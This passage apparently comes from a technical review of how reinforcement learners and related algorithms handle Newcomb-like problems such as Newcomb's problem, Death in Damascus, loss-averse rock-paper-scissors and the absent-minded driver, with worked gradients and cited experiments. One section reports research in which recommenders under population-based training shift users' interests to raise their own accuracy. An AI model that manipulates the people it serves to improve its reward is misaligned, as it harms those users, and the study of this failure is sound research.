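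Newcomb's M is not symmetric, and the policy REINFORCE learns depends on this asymmetry. The outcomes "one box taken, both forecast" and "both taken, one box forecast" each occur with probability p(1 − p), and their payoffs are 0 and 15. If we swap these two payoffs, every policy still earns 5 + 5p, but the action values change. One box is now worth 15 − 5p and both boxes are worth 5 − 5p, so REINFORCE learns to take one box, the opposite of what it learns in the original game. An updateless agent considers only what each policy earns, so it has no reason to treat the two games differently.

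J depends only on the symmetric part of the table, (M + Mᵀ)/2. The ordinary gradient also depends on the antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, which does not affect any policy's return. In Newcomb's problem, the symmetric part contributes +2.5 to the ordinary slope and the antisymmetric part contributes −7.5, so the slope is −5.

### Crediting the predictor's draw

One way to correct REINFORCE, based on the formula, is to treat the forecast as a second action by the agent, since it comes from the same distribution as the action. The update then also includes the slope of the forecast's log-probability, which is 1 − p if the box is full and −p if it is empty. At p = 0.5, this doubles the credit when action and forecast agree and cancels it when they differ. The pushes in the earlier table become +10, 0, 0 and −5, and their average is the full gradient, +1.25.

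This works for any M, because

E[ M(a, b) (∇log π(a) + ∇log π(b)) ] = Σ M(a, b) ∇[π(a)π(b)] = ∇J.

The repair restores the reward term that the standard derivation of the policy gradient sets to zero.

It needs no extra deployments, but the agent must see the forecast, which the contents of the opaque box reveal in this case, and must know how the forecast depends on its policy. With the imperfect predictor from the previous section, which reads the policy with accuracy A, the response term shrinks from 10 to 10(2A − 1). The full slope is then 20A − 15, so one-boxing is the better policy only if A is above 0.75.

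An agent that assumes every forecast is accurate will therefore learn a poor policy if the predictor is unreliable. Against a predictor that tosses a coin, this version of REINFORCE settles at p = 0.75 and earns an average of 6.25, while always taking both boxes would earn an average of 10.

The information is easiest to get when the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Whoever controls the training can then log the copy's action and assign credit to it as well as to the agent's own action. The same is possible when a language model trains against copies of itself.

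### Keeping a record for each policy

Another approach keeps a score for each policy instead of using gradients. Oesterheld starts from the complaint that counterfactuals can't be tested, which seems to make decision theories untestable too. A learner can still follow the law of effect and repeat what has worked well. He calls the link between this rule and evidential decision theory trivial to prove, but thinks the result is useful, partly because it shows how to implement a chosen decision theory with standard AI methods.

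Suppose the learner records the average payoff of each policy. It tries five policies, with p = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and deploys each long enough for the predictor to adapt. The averages settle at 5, 6.25, 7.5, 8.75 and 10. Each policy then behaves like an arm of an ordinary bandit with a fixed average payoff, so even Q-learning finds the best one if its "actions" are these five policies.

The price is a separate trial for every policy on the list, and the learner can't find a good policy that nobody put there.

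### Evolutionary search

Evolution also selects among whole policies, because successful ones multiply. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) model a population of predictors and a population of players who meet in random pairs. Predictors can observe which of two types a player is. One type considers its own predictability when calculating expected utility and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours the one-boxers. They add a causal analysis to show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, such as a choice affecting the past.

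With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, for example, one-boxers earn 10 and two-boxers earn 5 if predictors recognise types without error, however common each type is. If players reproduce in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation. One-boxers who start as 1% of the population become a majority after seven generations.

Suppose that predictors can't recognise types and know only the share x of one-boxers in the population. The opaque box is then full with probability x for everyone, so one-boxers earn 10x, two-boxers earn 10x + 5, and two-boxers take over. With x = 0.5, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers halves in one generation. So evolution favours one-boxing only if the prediction each player faces depends on that player's own type.

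Modern evolution strategies apply the same idea to the parameters of a neural network. The algorithm makes N copies of the current parameters θ, adds random noise σεₙ to each copy, measures the reward Rₙ that each copy earns and moves θ towards the successful ones:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Rₙ εₙ.

In a small case, the parameter is p itself, its current value is 0.5, and the search tests two copies of the policy at 0.6 and 0.4. If the predictor uses each copy's own p, the copy at 0.6 earns 8 and the copy at 0.4 earns 7, so the search raises p. If the predictor uses only their average, 0.5, the payoffs are swapped and the search lowers p.

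Because the noise changes all the parameters at once, the algorithm doesn't need a separate trial for each one. Researchers long assumed that it still wouldn't work for large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They needed only 30 noisy copies per step, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 20.1% and 32.5%.

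Countdown doesn't react to the model's policy, so these results are evidence about how much compute policy search needs, not about Newcomb's problem. They do weaken the objection that searching over policies can't scale to large networks. But in a reactive environment, each of the 30 copies would have to be tested in an environment that has adapted to it, so every step would need 30 newly adapted environments. Adaptation is quick if the predictor is a program but very slow if it is a population of drivers.

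Qiu and colleagues had each copy always choose its most probable next word, so that differences in reward came only from the parameters. A copy tested this way on a fixed version of Newcomb's problem takes either one box every time or both every time. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, but the search could never find the best policy in a problem where that policy randomises.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train models to judge their own knowledge. The reward depends on how a model's direct answer relates to its answer about that answer, which the paper describes as the main obstacle to standard gradient-based training, since that works on individual examples. Newcomb's problem poses a similar difficulty because the payoff depends on two outputs of one policy, the forecast and the action. Gradient-based training can overcome this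 obstacle if the algorithm logs both outputs and credits both with the joint reward, as in the repair to REINFORCE above.

### An evolutionary loop around a short-sighted learner

Evolutionary search can also factor in the environment's reaction when nobody intends it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting increases the agent's reward in the current round but lowers it in the next. They set the discount factor to 0, so that only the current reward counts and the agent should always defect.

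They then added population-based training as an outer loop around the learner. It trains several learners in parallel, ranks them at regular intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that cooperates benefits later from having done so, so it can outscore a defector over a whole interval. Adding the outer loop often led to cooperation, although the reward and the discount factor had not changed. The outer loop compares whole learners, including the situations they have created, whereas the inner learner compares actions in a situation that its past has already fixed.

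Krueger and colleagues consider this a failure. They worry that a recommendation system could raise its accuracy by changing its users' interests. In their simulation, recommenders with the outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in those interests. A designer may prefer a learner that ignores some of the ways its environment reacts.

The proposed remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so each one faces a situation that others created. This breaks the link between a learner's habits and its own rewards, much as happens when predictors know only the population average. It removed the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't work well in the recommendation simulation.

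### Value functions that take the policy as input

Evolution strategies discard their measurements after each step. A learner can instead use them to build a model of J, which predicts the return of policies it has not deployed. Bell and colleagues say that this idea avoids their learners' problem in principle, but they leave open how practical it is.

Harb and colleagues train a network on pairs of a policy and its measured return. Feeding in all of a policy's weights works badly when the policy has several layers, so they describe the policy by its behaviour. They present it with a set of artificial states and record its action probabilities in each. They train these states along with the rest of the network to make the recorded probabilities as informative as possible. Once the network predicts returns well, its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is an estimate of ∇J, which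 can be used to improve the policy without further trials.

In Newcomb's problem, there would be a single state and the description would be p. A straight line through the two measurements at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 correctly predicts a return of 10 at p = 1. The slope of this line includes the response term because each return was measured in the environment that the policy had produced. For the same reason, the return of 7.5 recorded at p = 0.5 stays valid after the agent changes p, as long as the predictor's rule doesn't change, whereas an old estimate of the value of taking one box becomes wrong as soon as p changes.

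Experiments in two fixed environments give an idea of how much data this takes. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Harb and colleagues created 1,000 random policies, ran each for 100 episodes, and trained the network only on those that scored 30 or less out of a possible 100. Gradient ascent through the network still found linear policies that scored about 70 and policies with a hidden layer that scored near the maximum. On Swimmer, where a simulated worm learns to move forward, they used 2,000 policies with 500 runs each, or a million runs. The policies they found scored around 250 at best and beat three leading algorithms of the time.

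Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, kept the probing states and combined them with a value function trained directly on observed returns. They improved a policy by changing how it acts in the probing states to raise the predicted return.

Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, went back to raw parameters and scaled up the data. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a set speed. They ran 4,096 noisy versions of the policy at once, each in its own simulation, and matched strong standard methods. With fewer than 2,048 simulations, the robot didn't reach a quarter of the maximum score. They also had to clip the parameters to a narrow range, because otherwise the parameters kept growing and the learned function became unreliable. One graphics card could run all the simulations,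 but in a reactive environment each simulation would also have to contain a predictor that has access to the version of the policy being run there.

A related design makes the policy an extra input to the action value, so the agent learns Q(s, a, π). *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes the gradient of J for such a function as two terms. The first sums each action value times the slope of that action's probability, and the second is the average slope of the action values with respect to the policy. For Newcomb's problem, Q(one box, p) = 10p and Q(both, p) = 10p + 5, so the first term is −5 and the second is +10, the same split as at the start of this section.

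Bai and colleagues had a different purpose for the second term, which was to capture how an action's value in a fixed environment with many steps depends on the policy the agent will follow later. In Newcomb's problem there is no later step, so the whole term comes from the predictor. An agent that learned this function accurately would take one box without anyone telling it that a predictor exists.

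Learning it accurately is hard because the method is meant to reuse experience from other policies. Suppose the agent uses records from a time when p was 0.9 to estimate the value of taking one box at p = 0.2. Its estimate would be 9, but the correct value is 2. If the agent does this for every p, its estimates no longer vary with the policy and the second term vanishes. Bai and colleagues prove their guarantees for fixed rewards and transitions, where such reuse is harmless. In a reactive environment, the agent has to keep track of which policy was in force when it received each reward.

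### The infra-Bayesian agent

All the methods so far learn from deployed returns or from logged forecasts. Aryal and colleagues instead use a model of the environment to calculate the return each policy would get. Their agent implements infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses can't include an exact description of the world.

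An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent may also have a set of hypotheses to which it assigns no probabilities. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis for that policy, which is called the maximin rule. In one experiment, the first of two arms gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 instead of 0.3.

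The agent draws an action from its chosen policy and passes both the action and the policy to the environment, so the simulated predictor responds to the policy the agent chose.

In the Newcomb experiment, with prizes of 1 and 10 and a predictor of accuracy A, the ordinary slope is −1 and the response term is 10(2A − 1). Always taking one box earns 10A on average, and always taking both earns 11 − 10A. At an accuracy of 0.9, one box earns 9 and both earn 2. At 0.5, one box earns 5 and both earn 6. The agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible at each accuracy Aryal and colleagues tried.

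A maximin agent that knew only that A lies between 0.5 and 1 would choose by tossing a fair coin. This earns 5.5 whatever A is, and no policy guarantees more. Always taking one box guarantees 5, and always taking both guarantees 1. A Bayesian agent that considered all these accuracies equally likely would take one box and expect 7.5. The maximin agent would also take one box if it knew that A was at least 0.8, since that would guarantee 8.

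The theory also has a rule for observations that suits an updateless agent. When an observation rules out a possible course of events, the agent still counts that course's expected value as a fixed amount. For instance, if the heads branch of a fair coin toss was worth 10, the agent still counts 5 for it after the coin lands tails. This is meant to keep its later judgements consistent with those it would have made at the start. The player in Newcomb's problem observes nothing before choosing, so the experiment doesn't test this rule.

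Aryal and colleagues measured how much an agent loses by being cautious when the better of two arms might be a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. They recorded regret, the shortfall from what an agent with full knowledge would earn. When 99% of worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a greedy Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure there was no trap. When only 1% of worlds contained it, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probabilities.

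The agent needs no trial deployments in Newcomb's problem, but only because it starts with the payoffs and the predictor's rule. The current version handles only problems with a single state, where a grid of eleven values of p is enough. Using the same grid for each of ten separate two-way decisions would mean comparing about 26 billion policies.

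## Death in Damascus and rock-paper-scissors against a copy

In Newcomb's problem, the best policy and the only ratifiable one each stick to a single action, but in Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, the best policy is to toss a coin. Death is coming tomorrow for a traveller in Damascus, who can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted the traveller's choice and picked that city, so the traveller dies if the prediction is right. Deciding on either city is therefore a reason to choose the other.

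In the version that Bell and colleagues use, Death goes to Aleppo with the same probability as the traveller, survival pays 10 and death pays 0. A traveller who always makes the same choice always dies, while one who tosses a fair coin earns 5 on average. For their experiment they changed one payoff, so that meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5. Let a be the probability of going to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a, Damascus is worth 10a, and the deployed return is

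J = a(10 − 5a) + (1 − a)10a = 20a − 15a².

| a | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The return peaks at a = 2/3, which is also the only point where the two cities are worth the same. So the best policy here is the only ratifiable one.

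Following the ordinary gradient also leads to a = 2/3. Its slope is the difference between the two values, 10 − 15a, and the full slope is 20 − 30a, so both are positive below 2/3 and negative above it. The full slope is exactly twice the ordinary one because the payoff table is symmetric. The traveller gets 10 for being in Aleppo while Death is in Damascus, and the same for the reverse.

### Why the choice rule matters

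An ε-greedy learner can't settle at 2/3, because it always favors one city. With ε = 0.1, its only two policies are a = 0.9 and a = 0.1. At a = 0.9 Damascus has the higher value, so the learner's estimates eventually favor Damascus and it switches to a = 0.1. Aleppo then has the higher value, and the learner eventually switches back. Shrinking ε moves both policies further from 2/3. By Theorem 2, the policy can only converge to 2/3, so a learner that keeps exploring while ε goes to zero never converges.

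A softmax agent can choose Aleppo with probability 2/3 at any temperature β if its estimate for Aleppo is higher than its estimate for Damascus by β ln 2, or about 0.69β. This gap shrinks to zero as β does, which fits the true values, since they are equal at 2/3. With β fixed at 10, the policy and the values it produces are consistent at a = 0.55. At β = 1 they are consistent at 0.63, and at β = 0.1 at 0.66.

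The agent must not lower β too fast, though. Suppose early bad luck leaves it with an estimate of 4 for Damascus, while Aleppo reliably gives a reward of about 5. At β = 0.1 it then visits Damascus only about once in 22,000 rounds, so it effectively stays in Aleppo even though nearly every visit to Damascus would give 10.

Bell and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. They set the temperature to n^(−α) after n rounds, so a larger α means faster cooling. After 5,000 rounds, the temperature is about 0.08 with α = 0.3 and about 0.014 with α = 0.5. They counted a run as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. This cut-off is reasonable because Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the ratifiable policy but only 5 to an agent that always goes there. They varied α in steps of 0.025, with 20,000 runs for each value, and in steps of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, with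 510,000 runs for each value.

The agent converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough. The curve of success rates has a kink at α = 0.5, which kept appearing when the researchers repeated the experiment. They believe the kink is real but don't explain it.

Aryal and colleagues report that their grid-searching agent also behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus. It again knows the rules in advance and has no estimates that could keep it at a worse policy. The grid slightly limits its precision. For example, with steps of 0.1, the best available policy in the asymmetric version is a = 0.7, which earns 6.65.

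### A best policy that repels value learners

Slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show this. It has three actions, with probabilities x, y and z, and their expected rewards are

y + Kx, z + Ky and x + Kz.

K is 8788 × (x − 1/4)(y − 1/4)(z − 1/4) when the three probabilities x, y and z are all at least 1/4, and zero otherwise. It is about 5.09 when the agent plays each action with probability 1/3.

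The even mix is the only ratifiable policy. But near it, K is so large that whichever action the agent plays most also has the highest value. At probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the three actions have values of 2.00, 1.84 and 1.80. The agent therefore plays the first action even more, which moves it further from the even mix.

By Theorem 6, a softmax agent that explores forever, lowers its temperature towards zero and uses the same learning rate for every action almost surely never converges in this problem. The even mix is the only possible limit because it is the only ratifiable policy. To approach it, the agent would need its three value estimates to become equal. But as the temperature falls, a tiny lead in one action's estimate produces a much larger lead in its probability. Close to the even mix, a lead of 0.01 in probability makes an action worth at least 0.03 more. This difference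 in value is larger than the lead in the estimates, so on average the estimates move apart. The proof also needs some randomness in the rewards, which keeps the estimates from being exactly tied.

Bell and colleagues don't discuss what the even mix earns, but their formula gives 2.03, the most any policy can earn. The policy with probabilities 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 earns 1.89, and any policy that plays some action less than a quarter of the time earns less than 1/3. The value learner thus leaves the optimal policy even though that policy is ratifiable.

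The ordinary gradient uses the same action values, so it also pushes the agent away from the even mix. Further from the even mix, where K is zero, the values pull the agent back in, and it ends up circling the optimum. The full gradient accounts for the sharp drop in K when the policy becomes uneven. An agent that follows the full gradient in the action probabilities reaches the even mix from any starting point.

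### A local optimum in the coordination game

The full gradient has its own limits. In the coordination game against a copy, which pays 2 for matching on a and 1 for matching on b, we saw that both gradients lead to b if the agent plays a with a probability x below 1/3. The deployed return shows why:

J = 2x² + (1 − x)².

This curve has its minimum, 2/3, at x = 1/3, and the agent would have to pass through it to reach the better side. A value learner gets stuck in a similar way. At x = 0.1, a is worth 0.2 and b is worth 0.9, so an ε-greedy learner that usually plays b will keep doing so.

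With two actions, starting from an even mix avoids the trap. When J is U-shaped, its lowest point is nearer the worse end, so an agent that starts in the middle climbs to the better one. This also works for any other two-action table where the forecast comes from the agent's own policy, because J is always a parabola or a straight line.

The trick fails with three actions. Suppose the agent and its copy each get a reward of 3 if both choose a, 2 if both choose from b and c in any combination, and 0 otherwise. If the agent starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3, the expected reward is 1 for a and 4/3 for each of b and c. Both gradients therefore lead away from a, and the agent ends up with a reward of 2 instead of 3. To reach 3, it would have needed to start with a probability above 2/5 on a.

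An updateless agent would always play *a* in both games. If the problem is small, trying several starting points can help a gradient learner find that policy. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent, which has no starting point, plays the coordination game optimally.

### When the ratifiable policy is the worst one

In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent plays against an opponent who picks each move with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Whenever the two moves differ, the agent is as likely to lose as to win, so it gets −4.5 on average. With probabilities r, p and s for rock, paper and scissors, the moves differ with probability 2(rp + ps + sr), and

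J = −9(rp + ps + sr).

An agent that always plays the same move draws every time and earns 0, the best possible result. The even mix earns −3, the worst possible result, but it is the only ratifiable policy because only it makes all three moves worth the same. An agent that always plays rock, for example, would do better by switching to paper if the opponent kept playing rock.

*Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Bednarik and Hofbauer, 2017) gives the general formula for the even mix's expected payoff, which is (w − l)/3 if a win adds w and a loss subtracts l. When losses are larger than wins, this is less than the payoff of a draw, and the even mix repels all the standard continuous-time learning dynamics.

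So if a value learner converged, it would converge to the worst available policy. The next table shows the gradients when the agent plays rock 80% of the time.

| Move | Probability | Action value (ordinary gradient) | Response term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Paper | 0.1 | −0.2 | −7.9 | −8.1 |
| Scissors | 0.1 | −7.9 | −0.2 | −8.1 |

The ordinary gradient favours paper, which beats the opponent's frequent rock. But if the agent plays more paper, so does the opponent, and the agent's rock then loses more often. The response term accounts for these losses, and the full gradient favours rock by a wide margin.

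The full gradient generally pushes the agent toward whichever move is already the most common, so the agent ends up playing one move and earning 0. The exception is the even mix, where the full gradient is zero because the expected reward is at its minimum. Neural networks often start close to an even mix, so an agent might be slow to leave this worst policy, although the noise in its estimates would eventually push it away.

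The ordinary gradient keeps moving the policy from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Something similar happens even when wins and losses are equal. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) tests one policy-gradient method in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and finds that the policy cycles around the even mix, while its average over time converges to that mix.

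Bell and colleagues tested value learners in the loss-averse game. One was a softmax agent that averaged its estimates over its whole history and had a temperature of 1/log t after t rounds. It didn't settle in any of five runs. They conjecture that slowly cooled softmax agents never converge in this game, but couldn't prove it. In five runs, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 also switched between moves, staying with each move for longer and longer.

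This cycling barely reduces the ε-greedy agent's reward. The agent plays its currently preferred move 99% of the time and earns about −0.09 a round. An agent that always preferred rock and explored just as much would earn the same. Not converging to a ratifiable policy helps the learner here, since it would lose 3 a round if it did.

### How often each action gets played

A learner that never settles on a policy might still take each action a steady share of the time. Bell and colleagues looked for conditions that these long-run shares must meet. Their results apply to problems with a single state and to agents that become nearly deterministic, such as an ε-greedy agent whose ε goes to zero.

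Theorem 7 concerns the actions that keep a positive share. Each of them must pay the same when it is the agent's habit. By Theorem 8, if there is more than one such action, none of them may be strictly better than every alternative while it is the habit. Otherwise the agent would sooner or later stay with it for good. Theorem 9 covers actions whose share falls to zero although the agent tries them infinitely often. Such an action must either look no better than one of the usual actions when the agent tries it out, or pay less than they do once it becomes the habit. (This assumes that most of the trials happen while the agent is following one of its usual actions.)

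In asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always going to Damascus gives 0, so by Theorem 7 the two cities can't both keep a positive share of the choices. Theorem 9 rules out a share of 100% for Damascus, because an agent that always goes to Damascus would get 10 by trying Aleppo, and always going to Aleppo still gives 5. The only stable outcome left is to go to Aleppo nearly always.

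An agent that averages over its whole history shows how this happens. While it lives in Aleppo, an exploratory trip to Damascus yields 10 and raises its estimate for Damascus above 5. The agent switches, finds Death waiting, gets 0 and returns. About half its trips to Damascus therefore yield 10 and the rest yield 0, so they average 5, the same as Aleppo. The agent makes these short visits forever, so its policy never converges, but the visits take up a shrinking share of its time as ε falls. It gets about 5 a round, compared with 6.67 for the best policy.

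The theorems give only necessary conditions. In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, an even split between the three moves meets all of them, because each move yields 0 when the agent habitually plays it, and another move always looks better. Yet Bell and colleagues believe that an ε-greedy agent's shares of the three moves never settle in this game. They plotted the average direction in which the shares change and found no point that attracts them. Their claim is also a conjecture, but the five runs support it.

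### Fictitious play

Economists had seen the same behaviour decades earlier in fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts the opponent's past moves and picks the best response to those frequencies. Value learners average payoffs instead of counting moves, but Bell and colleagues point out that the results are similar. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, where each player's policy is a best response to the other's. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form such an equilibrium.

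Fictitious play always converges in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can be slow. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) shows that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player with a fixed rule for ties plays one move once, the next three times, the next five times and so on. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) calculates that the distance from equilibrium along one such path shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The paper then builds on this game to construct others in which convergence is even slower.

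In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play doesn't converge. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) repeats the calculation by computer from Shapley's starting point and finds the same cycle, in which the runs grow exponentially.

The loss-averse game belongs to a family studied by Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*. In these games, the moves beat each other in a cycle, a draw pays 0 and the mixed equilibrium pays less than 0. When the members of a large population all learn from the population's past moves, their play shifts away from the equilibrium from almost every starting point and keeps cycling. If all past rounds count equally, the shares of the moves never settle.

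If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10, each run of the same move eventually lasts nine times as long as all the play before it. In the long run, a player switches from rock to paper only when rock makes up 100/111 of all past moves, scissors 10/111 and paper 1/111. By the next switch, paper makes up 100/111 and rock only 10/111, so the history is ten times as long. This comes close to proving Bell and colleagues' conjecture about ε-greedy agents, but a value learner learns only from the payoff of the move it made, while a fictitious player calculates what every move would have earned.

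If recent rounds count for more, as they do with a constant learning rate, Benaïm and colleagues show that the players go round the cycle at a steady pace, so the long-run shares do converge. In the loss-averse game they would converge to one third each, by symmetry. These shares would match the even mix, but the players would not have learned to play it. At any given time nearly all of them would be playing the same move, so they would earn about 0 a round, while the even mix earns −3. Benaïm and colleagues think this explains some market experiments in which prices kept cycling although their averages were close to equilibrium.

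The same cycles appear whether a learner picks the best action outright or adjusts its probabilities gradually. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, compare a continuous version of fictitious play with the replicator dynamic, which raises each action's probability in proportion to how far its value exceeds the average. The replicator dynamic is closely related to the ordinary policy gradient, since both use the same action values and hold the other players' behaviour fixed. They prove that a cycle of moves is stable under one dynamic if and only if it is stable under the other. The theorem covers separate players, each with its own policy, but it suggests that replacing a greedy value learner with the ordinary policy gradient won't stop the cycling.

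## The absent-minded driver and counterfactual mugging

In the problems so far, someone other than the agent drew a forecast or a move from the agent's policy, and the ordinary gradient gave no credit for that draw. The absent-minded driver also involves two draws from one policy, but the agent makes both. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

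A driver sits in a bar and plans the way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and pays 0, the second leads home and pays 4, and a driver who passes both ends up in a motel, which pays 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember at either one whether there was another before it. The plan therefore comes down to one number, the probability p of continuing at any exit. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

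J = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This peaks at p = 2/3, where the driver earns 4/3 on average. Always continuing earns 1, always exiting earns 0 and tossing a fair coin earns 1.25. The best policy is random even though the road doesn't react to the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in a fixed environment this can happen only if the agent may meet the same situation twice in one run without noticing.

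### Why the ordinary gradient is exact here

With p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) as before, REINFORCE multiplies a trip's payoff by the sum of 1 − p for each decision to continue and −p for an exit.

| Trip | Payoff | Probability at p = 1/2 | Push on θ | Probability at p = 2/3 | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit at once | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| continue, then exit | 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/9 | −4/3 |
| continue twice | 1 | 1/4 | +1 | 4/9 | +2/3 |

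The pushes on θ average +0.25 at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 2/3. The true slope of J with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(4 − 6p), which gives the same two values. There is no response term because both draws from the policy are actions the driver takes, and REINFORCE credits both.

Now suppose the driver chose only at the first exit, and a predictor sampled the action at the second exit from the same policy. Every policy would earn the same as before. But REINFORCE would be applied to only one action per trip, so the slope it follows with respect to p would be 4 − 3p, the value of continuing minus the value of exiting. This is positive for every p, so the learner would end up always continuing and earn 1. Adding the missing response term, −3p, recovers the correct slope, 4 − 6p.

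### What an action is worth at an unknown exit

A driver at an exit doesn't know which one it is, so the value of an action has to be an average over both. Each trip visits the first exit once and the second exit p times on average. If the driver weights the exits by these visits, the chance of being at the first one is 1/(1 + p). Continuing is worth 4 − 3p at the first exit and 1 at the second, while exiting is worth 0 and 4. The averages are

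continue: (4 − 2p)/(1 + p), exit: 4p/(1 + p).

Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that both averages equal 1.6 at p = 2/3. This is more than the 4/3 that a trip earns on average, because trips that reach the second exit are counted twice. The slope of J is 4 − 6p, which equals the gap between the two averages multiplied by the expected 1 + p visits per trip. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state the general rule that the slope of J with respect to an action's probability is the expected number of visits times the visit-weighted value of that action.

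A greedy learner can't settle on continuing with probability p = 2/3. If it always continues, half its visits are to the second exit, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1, and it switches to exiting. Once it always exits, it only reaches the first exit. Continuing there is worth 4, since the driver would leave at the next exit, so it switches back. With ε = 0.1 it alternates between p = 0.9, with an expected payoff of 1.17, and p = 0.1, with an expected payoff of 0.37. A softmax learner can settle near 2/3 if its temperature falls slowly, much as in asymmetric Death in Damascus.

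All this assumes that the learner records the whole payoff that followed each action. After continuing at the first exit, SARSA and Q-learning instead estimate the payoff from the rest of the trip using their own table, where both exits share one entry per action. With γ = 1, the two entries are equal at p = 1/3, where both are 1, although the true expected payoff of continuing at the first exit is 3. A softmax version that settles at this point averages a payoff of 1 per trip, the same as always continuing. The usual guarantees for these algorithms don't apply because they assume that the agent can tell its states apart.

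### Changing plans on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein presented the problem as a paradox. Suppose the driver can't randomise and so plans to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving has an expected value of 2, while continuing is worth 1. The driver would then like to change the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

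Randomising doesn't remove the problem if the driver can pick a new p for the rest of the trip. Under the plan p = 2/3, a driver at an exit believes with probability 3/5 that it is the first, and the best new plan is then p = 1/3. Only p = 4/9 is still the best plan when the driver reconsiders it in this way. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that the conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only the present choice and takes any other choice on the trip as given. Exiting and continuing are then worth the same at p = 2/3, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. They found both ways of reasoning appealing and endorsed neither as universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but are not inconsistent.

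In his blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why anyone needs the probability of being at the first exit. An updateless agent works out the best plan while still in the bar, then carries it out. A commenter tried to make reasoning on the road work by letting the beliefs depend on p, and arrived at p = 0.53. The commenter also found the mistake in this calculation, which counts a trip past two exits twice even though it yields only one payoff. A learning algorithm can make the same mistake if it scores policies by their average payoff per decision instead of per trip.

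| What the driver or learner does | p | J |
|---|---|---|
| maximises payoff per trip, or equalises the true action values | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| maximises payoff per decision | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| picks a plan that survives review of the rest of the trip | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| equalises the estimates of SARSA or Q-learning | 1/3 | 1.00 |

### Taylor's theorem

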